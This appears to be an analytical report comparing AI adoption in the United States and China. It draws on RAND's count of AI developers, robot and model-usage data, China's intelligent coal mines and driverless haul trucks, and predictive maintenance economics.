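The closest thing to a comparison is a Microsoft estimate, cited in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, that 15.4% of working-age people in China use AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

China's 15.4% is a share of people and the Census Bureau's 21% is a share of firms, so the two shouldn't be compared. Microsoft's figures for the two countries can at least be compared with each other, and they imply that an American is about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as someone in China. But China has more than four times as many people of working age, so the same rates also imply that it has over twice as many users. A company selling subscriptions might care about the total, while an economist studying productivity would want the rate.

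Neither figure is a good measure of AI use in factories. A plant could use AI cameras to inspect every part even if few of its workers have ever used a chatbot. Whether Chinese manufacturers use AI more than American ones is an open question, and the widely repeated claim that they do is based on other kinds of evidence.

### RAND's count of AI developers

The most thorough of that evidence is in *AI Development in the United States and China*, which the American research organization RAND published on 17 August 2026. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) presents it in English, and the Chinese journal 文化纵横 published a condensed translation. RAND's researchers wanted data on the whole industry to replace two weak sources of evidence, the activities of a few famous companies and the intentions in government plans.

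RAND began with 26,629 candidates, drawn from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. To qualify, a company had to be run for profit, have its headquarters in the US or China and develop its own AI. This ruled out universities, government institutes and firms that only installed other companies' systems. A language model sorted the candidates, and RAND excluded a firm if the model's reasons for including it contained a word like "possibly" or "seems", according to Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). That left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies. AI search agents, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ran about 30 searches on each company and recorded what it made and for whom.

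About 19% of firms in each country develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on, and about 10% sell access to models. Most of the rest make products for specific jobs. In each country, 19% of firms use reinforcement learning, but American firms mainly use it to improve language models' answers, while Chinese firms mainly use it to control robots, vehicles and production lines.

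The markets they serve differ more. The table gives RAND's percentages and the approximate number of firms each represents. A firm can appear in several rows.

| Field or product | US firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and life sciences | 28% (208) | 17% (74) |
| Scientific research | 10% (74) | 5% (22) |
| Cybersecurity | 7% (52) | 3% (13) |
| Manufacturing | 15% (111) | 30% (131) |
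| Transport | 15% (111) | 26% (114) |
| Energy | 6% (45) | 12% (53) |
| Humanoid robots | 2% (15) | 12% (53) |
| Ground and four-legged robots | 16% (119) | 24% (105) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% (52) | 14% (61) |

The two countries have similar numbers of AI firms in manufacturing, about 131 to 111, although China's percentage is twice as high. The United States has slightly more firms in ground robots. By number of firms, China's clearest lead is in humanoid robots and America's is in health care. The percentages measure how each country's AI companies are divided among industries, so a country with many software companies will have a low percentage in manufacturing even if it has plenty of firms there.

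The study also counts companies that develop AI rather than companies that use it, so "30%" means that 30% of Chinese AI developers serve manufacturing, not that 30% of Chinese manufacturers use AI. A developer might have two customers or ten thousand, and some of them might be abroad. An American factory can also buy its inspection system from a German company that isn't in the data.

Company structure further complicates the link between makers and users. In China, 56.6% of the developers belong to a larger group with other businesses, compared with 28.8% in the United States. About 16% of the Chinese developers build AI mainly for their parent company's use, compared with 10% of the American ones. Many of these in-house developers are in utilities, banks and telecom companies. When a power company's engineers build a system for its grid, the company is both maker and user, and the system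 may never appear in sales figures.

### How missing data affects the study

RAND relied mainly on English-language sources, and Chinese firms publish less about their technology. It could not identify the model architecture used by 56% of American firms and 68% of Chinese ones. For the learning method, the figures were 35% and 60%.

Missing data on this scale can make the two countries look different when they aren't. RAND recorded supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, at 56% of American firms and 35% of Chinese ones. If those are shares of all firms, then among firms with a known method, 86% of American firms (56 of every 65) and 88% of Chinese firms (35 of every 40) use supervised learning, so the difference nearly disappears. This calculation assumes that firms that publish nothing resemble those that publish something, which may be wrong, but comparing the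 raw percentages requires a worse assumption, that firms that publish nothing don't use the method at all.

The differences RAND found in sector and product are more reliable. Missing information would usually lower the Chinese percentages, so it can't easily explain why China's are higher in robots and manufacturing. The way RAND searched for companies might explain part of the difference. Professional networking profiles are less common in China, so RAND could easily miss a Chinese startup with no papers or patents, but not the research arm of a carmaker or an appliance group. Huxiu reports that more than 140 Chinese companies make humanoid robots, whereas RAND's 12% corresponds to about 53 companies. Some of the others may fall outside RAND's definition because they buy their AI from suppliers, but RAND itself treats its Chinese counts as minimums.

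People checked the AI agents' work on a random sample of 25 firms, and RAND kept only the categories with more than 90% agreement between people and agents. Because the sample is small, even if they agreed on 23 of the 25 firms, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

### Where "61% against 26%" comes from

On 21 September 2026 CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, published *61% vs. 26%*, an opinion article by Tian Feng, who runs a Chinese AI think tank. Tian (2026) calls this comparison "the number behind the real US-China AI divide". The figures match RAND's finding that 61% of American AI developers make only software, compared with 26% of Chinese ones, so they almost certainly come from RAND.

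RAND produced the figures by having AI agents read public web pages and papers about firms that already develop AI and classify the firms' products. It did not survey companies about their use of AI.

RAND's figures support the claim that Chinese AI companies are more involved with physical products. Missing data alone could explain the gap only if it affected about 57% of the Chinese firms and none of the American ones, and even that would not explain China's higher shares in three types of robot and vehicle. The gap is much narrower in numbers of firms. Excluding software-only companies leaves about 290 American firms and 324 Chinese ones that make something physical or that RAND could not classify.

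The figures don't show which economy uses more AI. Software runs in factories too, and a company that sells only software may have more industrial customers than one that makes robots.

### Industrial robots

China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, which summarizes Stanford's AI Index. The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that compiles the data, counted about 295,000 new robots in China and 34,000 in the United States.

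China installed nearly nine times as many robots as the US in a single year, but it also has several times as many factory workers, which would cancel much or all of its lead per worker. Annual installations also leave out robots already in use, and a country that automated its car plants long ago may have many of these and buy few new ones. Comparing how automated the two countries' factories are would require the number of robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing workers, with both countries defining a manufacturing worker the same way.

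Counting robots is a poor way to measure AI use. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that traditional ones use limited AI. The count also misses AI outside robots, such as software that routes a mine's trucks or predicts when a pump will fail. The Foundation expects robots to use much more AI in the near future, which would give a country with many robots more places to use it. But a country can buy many robots without being a leading maker of them. The Foundation still considers China a secondary player in the industry, with Japanese and European firms holding about 85% of the market for traditional robots.

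### Usage records and open models

Usage records avoid the problems of self-reporting because a computer logs every request. RAND used data from the model marketplace OpenRouter. In late 2024, American models handled 85% to 90% of the tokens that went to the seven most-used models there, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026, the two countries' shares were about equal. Six of the nine busiest suppliers at the end of that month were Chinese, and all six published the weights of their flagship models.

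American models have a much larger share of use among the general public than on OpenRouter. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), an earlier RAND study, measured visits to chatbot websites around the world and found that American models received about 93% of them in August 2025. Part of the difference is timing, since Chinese models gained most on OpenRouter in early 2026. Price probably explains much of the rest. Programmers on OpenRouter pay for every token, and RAND found that Chinese models offered similar performance for a quarter to a fifth of the price, while most visitors to chatbot websites use a free version.

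Both sets of records identify the country that made a model, not the country where industry uses it. When an American company runs Kimi, a Chinese model, that use counts toward China's share even though the adoption is American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

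AI use in Chinese factories is hard to track for the same reason. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models help China's manufacturing, logistics and robotics. A manufacturer can train an open model further on its own maintenance logs or inspection photographs. Wide use then produces more data from real machines, and developers can use that data to build better industrial systems that more factories will want. USCC thinks this advantage may grow over time. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on factories sharing their data with developers, which a factory that chose an open model to keep its data private may not want to do.

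### AI Plus and the incentive to report success

The Chinese government is trying to spread AI through industry. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose tool rather than to achieve AGI. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has most of its effect through the industries that adopt it, and the AI Plus policy applies that idea to AI. CSIS describes the approach as combining investment in core industries, reliable open-source platforms, and the integration of AI into the wider economy.

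In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. What counts as penetration is open to interpretation. The targets are not adoption rates for firms, so they are not comparable with the Census Bureau's 21%.

Targets like these give officials and managers a reason to report as much use as they can. Suppose a province has 1,000 large factories and its leaders want 70% of them to use AI. They could meet the target either by helping 700 factories rebuild their production lines or by getting 700 managers to install a chatbot. The pressure is probably strongest on state-owned companies, because their managers answer to the same state that sets the targets. *China's AI Policies* says the government uses these companies to steer AI into the economy. An American firm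 filling in the Census Bureau's form has much less to gain from reporting that it uses AI.

A provincial count of "smart factories" is therefore evidence only that AI systems have been announced or installed. It doesn't establish that workers use the systems or that output has improved. Chinese reports may still be accurate, and American companies exaggerate to impress investors.

Official plans are also an unreliable guide to what firms do. Beijing has promoted neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, and designs that might replace the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. RAND found no sign that Chinese companies favor them more than American companies do, although it could not identify the architecture used by two thirds of the Chinese firms. Humanoid robots, which the government also promotes, are much more common among Chinese developers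 than among American ones. According to Huxiu, the state can supply money and customers but can't easily dictate technical choices, and companies use AI where their local economy needs it most.

### Does spread matter more than the best model?

In an October 2025 article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked what a country would gain by reaching AGI six months before its rival. He suggested that if both countries get there, the United States may be pursuing the wrong goal. On this view, a model's value depends on how much useful work people do with it, so a slightly worse model used in ten thousand factories is worth more than the best model used in a hundred.

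In simplified form:

gain to the economy = share of work that uses AI × improvement in that work

Suppose country A's model improves the work it is used for by 30%, and A uses it for 20% of all work. Country B's model improves work by only 20%, but B uses it for 40% of all work. Overall, A gains 6% and B gains 8%, so B gains more despite its worse model.

However, a lead in models may compound. Better models speed up research on the next ones and bring in revenue that pays for more chips. If A's improvement grows by half each year and B's by a quarter, and neither uses AI more widely, after two years A gains 13.5% and B 12.5%. But if B copies A's methods quickly enough for both to grow by half each year, B's gain stays larger even though its model is always exactly one year behind.

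The answer therefore depends on whether the lag between the two countries' models is growing. So far it isn't, at least for released models, which favors the argument for spread. But the lag could still grow, because the gap in compute is widening and AI is doing a growing share of AI research.

A short lead can also be valuable where being first matters. JPMorganChase gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at hacking. Organizations with early access can find and fix their own security flaws before attackers have anything as capable. Few uses of AI in a factory depend on being first in this way. For example, a steelworks that installs a better scheduling system six months late loses six months of savings.

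The formula does not account for uncertainty about the value of work on robots. According to Huxiu, RAND's researchers concluded that if progress toward stronger AI requires learning from the physical world, China's broader work on robots is insurance that the United States lacks. If larger language models are enough, China will have spent heavily on insurance it didn't need.

The argument for spread supports China's lead only if AI has spread further there, though it is often taken to show that China is winning. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared China with a group of advanced economies they call the G7+, which includes the United States. They judged China dominant in connected devices and the G7+ dominant in cloud computing and in digital applications and services, which are how most offices get their AI. Microsoft's estimates, the only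 adoption figures here that use the same definition for both countries, put the United States ahead.

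## Comparing AI in mines

In mining, analysts can count machines instead of relying on surveys. China had 3,843 driverless trucks in July 2026, while the United States had at most 166 a year earlier. But most of the Chinese trucks are much smaller than the American ones, and a mine can qualify for China's official "intelligent" label largely through older automation.

### What AI does in a mine

In an open-pit mine, shovels load coal, ore or waste rock into trucks, which haul it to a crusher or a dump. A driverless truck finds its position from satellite signals and follows a route on a digital map of the pit. Cameras, radar and laser sensors detect obstacles, and the truck stops or steers around them. A dispatch program assigns each truck to a shovel, and staff in a control room can take over in an emergency. Driving autonomously is easier in a mine than on public roads because the operator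 can keep the map up to date and the site contains few kinds of objects, as McNinch notes in *Machine Situational Awareness*, a US government research project.

Much of the technology in driverless trucks is older than modern AI. The Japanese maker Komatsu launched the first commercial system in 2008, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Neural networks were still poor at recognizing objects then. A system can work without them if it has accurate positioning and fixed routes and the mine keeps people out of the way. Machine learning helps a truck's computer distinguish a person from a rock, which makes it safer for driverless and staffed vehicles to share a road. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) reports that they already do so in China. A count of driverless trucks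 therefore includes some with little modern AI.

In a mechanized coal mine, a machine called a shearer cuts back and forth along the coal face with rotating drums, while hydraulic supports hold up the roof and move forward after each pass. In "memory cutting", an operator steers the shearer once, and the machine records the height of the drums at each point and repeats the pass without collecting any information about the coal. Adaptive cutting is harder, because the shearer has to adjust to changes in the seam.

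Sensors underground measure methane, carbon monoxide, airflow and the pressure on the roof supports. Alarms that sound when a reading passes a set limit are old technology. Newer systems use machine learning to forecast a burst of gas or a roof fall from many readings together, or to find people in dangerous places on video. Inspection robots also combine old and new technology. Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for underground mines that follows a preset route but adjusts its movements at obstacles.

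Mapping ore depends more on modern AI, because it involves finding patterns in large amounts of geological data. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Natural Resources unveiled AI-OreSeeking, which searches for mineral deposits, and AI-GeoMapping, which helps to draw geological maps. Xinhua reports that geologists tried AI-GeoMapping on nearly 100 map sheets, and that it identified bodies of rock with over 90% accuracy and made the work more than 50% more efficient. Even with an accurate map, discovering a deposit still requires drilling.

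### What makes a coal mine "intelligent"

At the end of 2025, China had 1,066 intelligent coal mines with more than 65% of the country's coal capacity, according to China National Coal Association figures cited by Xinhua. They are a minority of China's several thousand coal mines, but many are large. The government's new five-year plan for coal sets a target of 75% of capacity, China Energy News (2026) reported.

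China's 2021 national guide, *煤矿智能化建设指南（2021年版）*, defines an intelligent mine as one that combines AI, robots, cloud computing and other technologies with mining, so that its systems can sense, analyze, learn, predict and act together. These systems should cover every stage, from digging tunnels to washing coal and managing the business. The guide sets lower requirements for mines with difficult geology. The table shows the guide's limits on the number of workers at a coal face during a shift.

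| Mining conditions | Thin and medium seams | Thick seams |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Normally nobody | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 7 |
| Complex | No number set | No number set |

Where miners also collect coal that falls from above the cut, the limit is seven in both good and average conditions. In complex conditions, the guide calls for a partly intelligent face with central remote control. Mines with the same label may therefore differ greatly in how much of the work people still do.

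Provinces add their own grades. The Guizhou Energy Bureau's *贵州省智能煤矿评定办法（2024版）* (2024) sets primary, intermediate and advanced grades that underground and open-pit mines can apply for voluntarily. For the primary grade, an underground mine's production systems need to pass at only one coal face or one tunneling face. If the national figure counts the whole capacity of such a mine, it overstates how much coal comes from intelligent faces.

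The inspectors are not fully independent. Under the national rules for demonstration mines, which serve as models for the rest, provincial authorities organize inspections of local mines, but companies owned by the central government organize inspections of their own mines. The rules for the national pool of experts require a panel of at least five people, chosen at random from suitable specialists. Panelists may come from universities, research institutes, industry associations or coal companies, and must step aside if a case involves their own employer, which should prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest.

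Xinjiang, a large coal region in northwest China, had 63 smart mines accounting for over 97% of its coal output by the end of 2025, according to Sxcoal's *Xinjiang invests over 10 bln yuan in smart coal mines*. Yet in October 2025, the region's mine regulators circulated a draft notice telling companies to stop building "face projects" to satisfy inspectors. They complained that important systems were immature, worked badly together and were hard for miners to operate. Under the draft, mines that leave their systems unused for a long time could lose their grade.

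The regulators also proposed scoring mines on whether they use their systems routinely. An underground mine loses points if it uses memory or adaptive cutting for less than 80% of its cutting, or if randomly chosen workers can't operate the controls. An open-pit mine using trucks and shovels needs at least one group of driverless trucks in regular service, so most of its trucks could still have drivers. Mines score themselves every six months, and regulators check for false reports. The notice doesn't say how many mines have unused systems, but regulators probably proposed these rules because they had seen some.

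Chinese researchers report similar problems elsewhere. For *Research on the problems and countermeasures in the intelligent construction*, Zhou and Zhou (2024) surveyed 20 organizations in four provinces and regions for a mine-safety bureau. They found uneven progress and weaknesses in technology, standards and management. *Common difficulties and technology upgrade path of coal mine intelligent construction* (2026) concludes that the program has reached an "intermediate bottleneck", with mines struggling to keep systems in routine operation.

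The official wording has also become stronger. In a report on a national energy conference, Verdict wrote that nearly 1,000 mines had "initiated" intelligent construction. A few months later, in an article reproduced by BCCCI, an official of the coal association described nearly 1,000 mines as intelligent, which implies that they had working systems and had not merely started building them.

### Two driverless mines

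Huaneng, a state-owned power company, runs 100 driverless electric trucks at its Yimin open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The trucks have no cabs, according to Pitts, a mining journalist. China Daily reports that each has a 564-kilowatt-hour battery, which takes less than six minutes to swap. The mine can produce 35 million tonnes of coal a year, but the 100 trucks probably do only part of the hauling, since Huaneng plans to expand the fleet to between 300 and 500. The manager expects the trucks to save 15,000 tons of diesel a year, though electric trucks with drivers would save diesel too.

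Driverless trucks at Zhunneng, another coal producer in Inner Mongolia, average only about 20 kilometers per hour and work 15.6 hours a day, according to China Energy News (2025).

The best-documented American case is Freeport-McMoRan's copper mine at Bagdad, Arizona. Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025) describes how the company fitted 33 trucks with driverless equipment, widened roads, upgraded the communications network, built a control center and created a separate zone to keep people away from the trucks. The work took more than two years. Seven trucks with drivers were due to stop running at the end of 2025, making Bagdad the first major US mine with fully driverless haulage.

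Many people still work at the mine, including those who operate the shovels that load the trucks. About 80 former drivers moved to shovels and other mine equipment, and another 15 retrained for jobs in the driverless system. In all, 217 drivers found new roles in the company. That is more than five for each of the 40 trucks, because a truck that runs day and night needs several drivers.

Bagdad's driverless fleet had moved more than 50 million tons by May 2026, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026), which is good evidence of routine use. The same announcement wrongly calls the fleet the largest in North America. International Mining counted 140 driverless trucks at two neighboring Canadian mines run by the oil company Suncor.

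### Where the trucks work and who made them

The official Chinese count of more than 4,000 driverless trucks at the end of 2025 comes from the coal industry, and China Energy News says it is based on "incomplete statistics". A coal association official quoted by LINE Today says the number in open-pit coal mines rose from 88 in 2020. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower outside count, with 3,843 of the world's 5,684 driverless trucks in China in July 2026. The count includes trucks that are ready for driverless work but still have drivers. The two counts use different methods, but both show China leading by a wide margin.

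Neither source gives an American total. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* lists the five countries with the most driverless and remote-controlled mining equipment, and the United States isn't one of them. Brazil is fifth with 1.4%, so the American share must be smaller.

An earlier GlobalData count, reported by Mining Technology in July 2025, put the number of autonomous trucks worldwide at 3,832, including 2,090 in China, 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile. The United States therefore had at most 166, a remainder it shared with Brazil and all other countries. The American number has since grown. Bagdad's full fleet has been in service since August 2025, and *Nevada Gold Mines, Komatsu partner to elevate workplace safety* (2025) describes the automation of Nevada Gold Mines' 230- and 300-tonne trucks.

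The United States looks stronger as a maker of this equipment than as a user. Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, had 690 driverless trucks at work worldwide at the end of 2024. Even if all 166 unassigned trucks had been Caterpillars in the United States, about three quarters of its fleet would have been abroad, so the fleet's size mostly reflects other countries' use of AI. The company's first large customer was the Australian iron-ore company Fortescue, which started using the driverless trucks in 2012, according to Caterpillar (2026).

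By July 2026, Chinese companies led on this measure too. GlobalData ranks the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG first and second, ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar, with China's XCMG and Yutong next. Truck makers don't always supply the driving system. China's EACON fits its system to several makers' trucks and says it has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. Chinese suppliers also work abroad. EACON is running night shifts at a mine in Western Australia, and SANY has shipped driverless trucks to South America, according to Krishnan.

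### The same trucks by number, by load and by share

Truck counts don't account for differences in truck size. International Mining notes that EACON's are almost all "wide-body" trucks, a light type common in China, while Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* lists driverless models that carry from 190 to 370 tonnes. The table uses assumed average loads of 70 tonnes for Chinese trucks and 230 tonnes for Australian or American ones, with truck counts from July 2025, the last month with figures for both China and Australia.

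| | China | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks | 2,090 | 1,024 | At most 166 |
| Assumed load per truck | 70 tonnes | 230 tonnes | 230 tonnes |
| Total if every truck is full | 146,000 tonnes | 236,000 tonnes | At most 38,000 tonnes |

China had twice as many trucks as Australia, but Australia's fleet could carry about 60% more in total. Australia would still lead by load unless the average Chinese truck carried more than about 113 tonnes. China led the United States by about 13 to 1 in number of trucks but only about 4 to 1 in total load, if the United States had all 166 trucks. By July 2026, China had probably overtaken Australia by load. At the same assumed loads per truck, Australia would have needed about 1,170 trucks to match China, 146 more than a year earlier, but it had added only 97 in the previous year.

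Tonnes moved would be a better measure, because trucks differ in speed and working hours, but no country publishes a total. Bagdad's trucks have moved about 1.5 million tons each, and a 70-tonne truck would need more than three times as many trips to move that much. Dividing by national coal output would not help, because the known American fleets haul copper, gold and stone, and much of China's coal comes from underground mines that don't use these trucks.

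The share of trucks that are driverless is just as hard to calculate. NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, cited an estimate of more than 48,500 large haul trucks worldwide. GlobalData's 5,684 driverless trucks would be 12% of that number, but the estimate covers only trucks above 90 tons, which excludes most of the Chinese trucks GlobalData counts. Counting only Komatsu's 1,000 very large driverless trucks and Caterpillar's 690 gives about 3.5%. Single mines are easier to compare. Bagdad planned to make 100% of its trucks driverless, and a Chinese mine with many more driverless trucks may not have reached that share.

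### Why China has more

China mines far more coal than the United States. Coal supplied 51.4% of China's energy in 2025 (National Bureau of Statistics, 2026), and its larger mines and companies produced 4.83 billion tonnes that year (National Bureau of Statistics, *Energy Production in December 2025*, 2026). A supplier that develops a system for one coal mine can sell it to many others.

Danger is a strong reason to automate underground mining, and the national guide's central aims include reducing the number of workers and improving safety. The danger underground explains the intelligent-mine program better than it explains the trucks, which work in open pits.

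Wages are not the main reason China is ahead of the United States, since replacing five drivers per truck saves more money in Arizona than in Inner Mongolia. High wages may help explain Australia's early start. Some open-pit mines in China have trouble recruiting drivers, according to China Energy News. This gives them a reason to automate even where wages are lower.

The Chinese state also pushes mines to automate. It owns many of the largest coal companies, and local governments offer incentives. Shanxi province uses research subsidies and faster environmental reviews, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Under Xinjiang's draft notice, well-rated mines would get priority for subsidies and for permission to expand. This also creates an incentive to overstate progress, as the AI Plus policy's targets do. State ownership can't fully explain the automation,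 though, because the largest driverless fleet belongs to Guanghui Energy, a privately controlled company.

An older report for NIOSH found that American mines were adopting smart technology much more slowly than iron-ore mines in Western Australia. Bagdad shows how much a company must rebuild before driverless trucks can run, and a small quarry has fewer trucks to spread that cost over. McNinch's project aims to find cheaper methods that smaller American operators could use. Caterpillar is developing a simpler system with Luck Stone, whose driverless trucks in Virginia had hauled a million tonnes by July 2025.

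### Evidence that mines are safer or more productive

The table places the main claims on the evidence ladder. The Michigan entry is a quarry run by the lime producer Carmeuse, which chose driverless trucks in May 2026, according to Caterpillar (2026).

| Claim | Highest level with good evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China's 1,066 intelligent mines | Installed | Some mines may not use their systems |
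| China's driverless trucks | Installed; in routine use at some mines | One count includes trucks that still have drivers |
| AI-GeoMapping in China | Installed for trials | The results come from its promoters |
| Bagdad's 33 trucks | In routine use | The tonnage is the company's own figure |
| Nevada Gold Mines' trucks | Installed | The number in service is not public |
| Carmeuse's quarry in Michigan | Announced | The trucks have no public record yet |

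No claim in either country reaches the top level. In China Daily's *Shanxi speeds up smart coal mines* (2026), a department manager at an open-pit mine in Shanxi said the mine's accident rate fell by more than half after it removed drivers. The claim doesn't include the number of accidents or a comparison with similar mines that kept their drivers. The mine may also have improved its roads or training at the same time.

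National figures don't settle the question either. China's coal mines had 0.045 deaths per million tonnes in 2025, 23.7% fewer than the year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. On output of 4.83 billion tonnes, that is about 217 deaths, about 68 fewer than at the 2024 rate, and a single disaster could cancel that improvement. The rate was above 7 in the mid-1980s, so nearly all of the decline happened before the intelligent-mine program began in 2020.

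American regulators publish notices of individual deaths, which makes accidents easier to study. MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two haul trucks collided at Freeport's Morenci mine in Arizona and one of the drivers died. Removing drivers could prevent this kind of accident, but Freeport's only driverless fleet is at Bagdad. One case can't show how often driverless trucks prevent deaths or whether they cause other accidents. NIOSH expects automation to reduce workers' exposure to danger, but has sought research on its effects.

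Claims about productivity are no better supported. An official of China's coal association said that intelligent mining had raised output per worker by more than 20%. Large mines with good geology are the easiest to automate and would be more productive anyway, so a fair test would compare similar mines with and without the new systems over time. Before the full fleet of driverless trucks was running at its Heidaigou mine, Zhunneng set a target for them to reach 110% of the efficiency of trucks with drivers. The Chinese study that described the "intermediate bottleneck" also found tension between the cost of intelligent systems and their immediate financial return.

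Better evidence may come from other countries. *Global Perspectives on Mine Automation* (Haight, 2024) describes a US-funded study of automation and worker safety that covered mines in Australia, Sweden, Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Botswana and Canada. The study's only US site was an underground metal mine in Alaska.

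## Comparing AI in equipment maintenance

Most public figures on AI in equipment maintenance come from the firms that sell or run the systems, and they don't show whether the United States or China is ahead. Maintenance should in principle give better evidence of AI's effects than mining does, because companies can count breakdowns and see what they cost. The most careful evidence comes from auditors of the US armed forces, who found promising examples but no proof that AI had made more weapons ready for use.

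### From sensor to repair

A maintenance crew can wait for a machine to break, service it on a fixed schedule, or use predictive maintenance, which forecasts failures from data so the crew can make repairs beforehand. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, illustrates the difference with a tire. A fixed schedule might replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system uses sensor readings and records of earlier tires to pick a replacement date that doesn't waste tread or risk a blowout.

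For a pump, the sensors might measure vibration, temperature, pressure and electric current. Vibration is especially useful because a crack in the outer ring of a bearing makes a small knock whenever a ball rolls over it. In a simple bearing:

knocks per second = (number of balls / 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter / diameter of the circle the balls run in)

If a bearing has nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they travel around, and its shaft turns 25 times per second, the balls hit a defect in the outer ring 90 times per second. A strong vibration at that frequency is therefore a sign of damage to the outer ring.

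The software also needs a model of normal behavior, which it learns from months of data recorded while the equipment is running properly. Suppose it predicts that a bearing should be at 64°C under the current load, and readings usually fall within 3 degrees of the forecast. A reading of 70°C is 6 degrees above the forecast, so the system raises an alarm. A simple alarm set at 85°C would not go off.

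The software estimates a bearing's remaining life by projecting its temperature trend forward. If the bearing is about six degrees above normal and warming by one degree a week, and similar bearings have failed at about 15 degrees above normal, it has about nine weeks left. Bearings rarely wear at a steady rate, so a good system gives a range. A planner then decides whether to repair the pump at the next scheduled stop, order a part or wait.

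Machine learning can help at each step, but ordinary statistics can often do the same work. GAO notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always require AI.

### What language models have added

Forecasts of equipment failure depend on records of past failures, which often come from mechanics' hurried notes. If a log dates a failure a month late, the forecasting software may learn to treat the warning signs as normal. In *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) tested language models on logs with six kinds of error, such as typos, missing fields and wrong dates. The models handled generic errors well but had trouble with errors that required knowledge of the field to correct.

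Language models can also recommend how to respond to an alarm. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola, 2025) describes a system that converts vibration readings into text, uses a language model to look for anomalies, and searches manuals and the web for repair instructions. Working out which sensor would reveal a particular failure seems harder. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) reports that both large and small models did poorly on an earlier benchmark of this kind of reasoning.

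The US Army is testing a language model that answers questions about its repair manuals, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*. Soldiers can use a phone, tablet or laptop to ask about 200 to 250 digitized manuals. Early versions often made up answers, so the developers had the model navigate the manuals and pull text directly from them. About 4,000 users have given feedback, mostly requests to add equipment or change the procedures. The program doesn't predict failures yet, but the Army wants it to.

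### Why savings matter more than accuracy

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 pumps in a hypothetical factory will fail this month. A detector catches 16 of the failures and raises 49 false alarms. It classifies 947 pumps correctly (16 failing and 931 healthy), so its accuracy is 94.7%. A useless system that never raises an alarm would score 98%, because it would be right about all 980 healthy pumps.

Costs give a better comparison. Suppose a breakdown costs $50,000, a planned repair $10,000 and an inspection $1,000. The factory inspects a pump after every alarm and repairs it if the alarm was right.

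saving = failures caught × (breakdown cost − planned repair cost) − alarms × inspection cost

The detector saves 16 × $40,000 − 65 × $1,000 = $575,000 a month, not counting the price of the system. The table also includes a more cautious detector, B, and a second case in which breakdowns cost $12,000.

| System | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, $50,000 breakdowns | Total cost, $12,000 breakdowns |
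|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | $1,000,000 | $240,000 |
| Detector A | 16 | 49 | 94.7% | $425,000 | $273,000 |
| Detector B | 8 | 5 | 98.3% | $693,000 | $237,000 |

Detector A is the least accurate but saves the most money when breakdowns are expensive. When breakdowns are cheap, using it costs more than doing nothing. The same software could therefore be worth buying for an airline but not for a factory with plenty of spare pumps.

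The saving also depends on mechanics' willingness to act on the system's prompts, which GAO lists among the things predictive maintenance needs. If the factory's crew ignored half of detector A's alarms at random, the saving would fall by half.

### Civilian deployments

The American civilian figures come from a short summary of industry claims in GAO's report. Trucking sources said predictive maintenance had reduced roadside breakdowns by 20% and maintenance costs by $2,000 to $12,500 per truck per year. Railroads use trackside sensors to measure wheel and bearing temperatures and wheel shape as trains pass. This may reduce their annual maintenance costs by 8% to 10%.

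One airline told GAO that its system's prompts were valid more than 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many failures the system missed. In the invented factory, a detector that raised a single correct alarm all month would score 100% on this measure and save only $39,000. Another aviation company estimated that disruptions had fallen by 30% to 50%, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but the estimate lacks a baseline.

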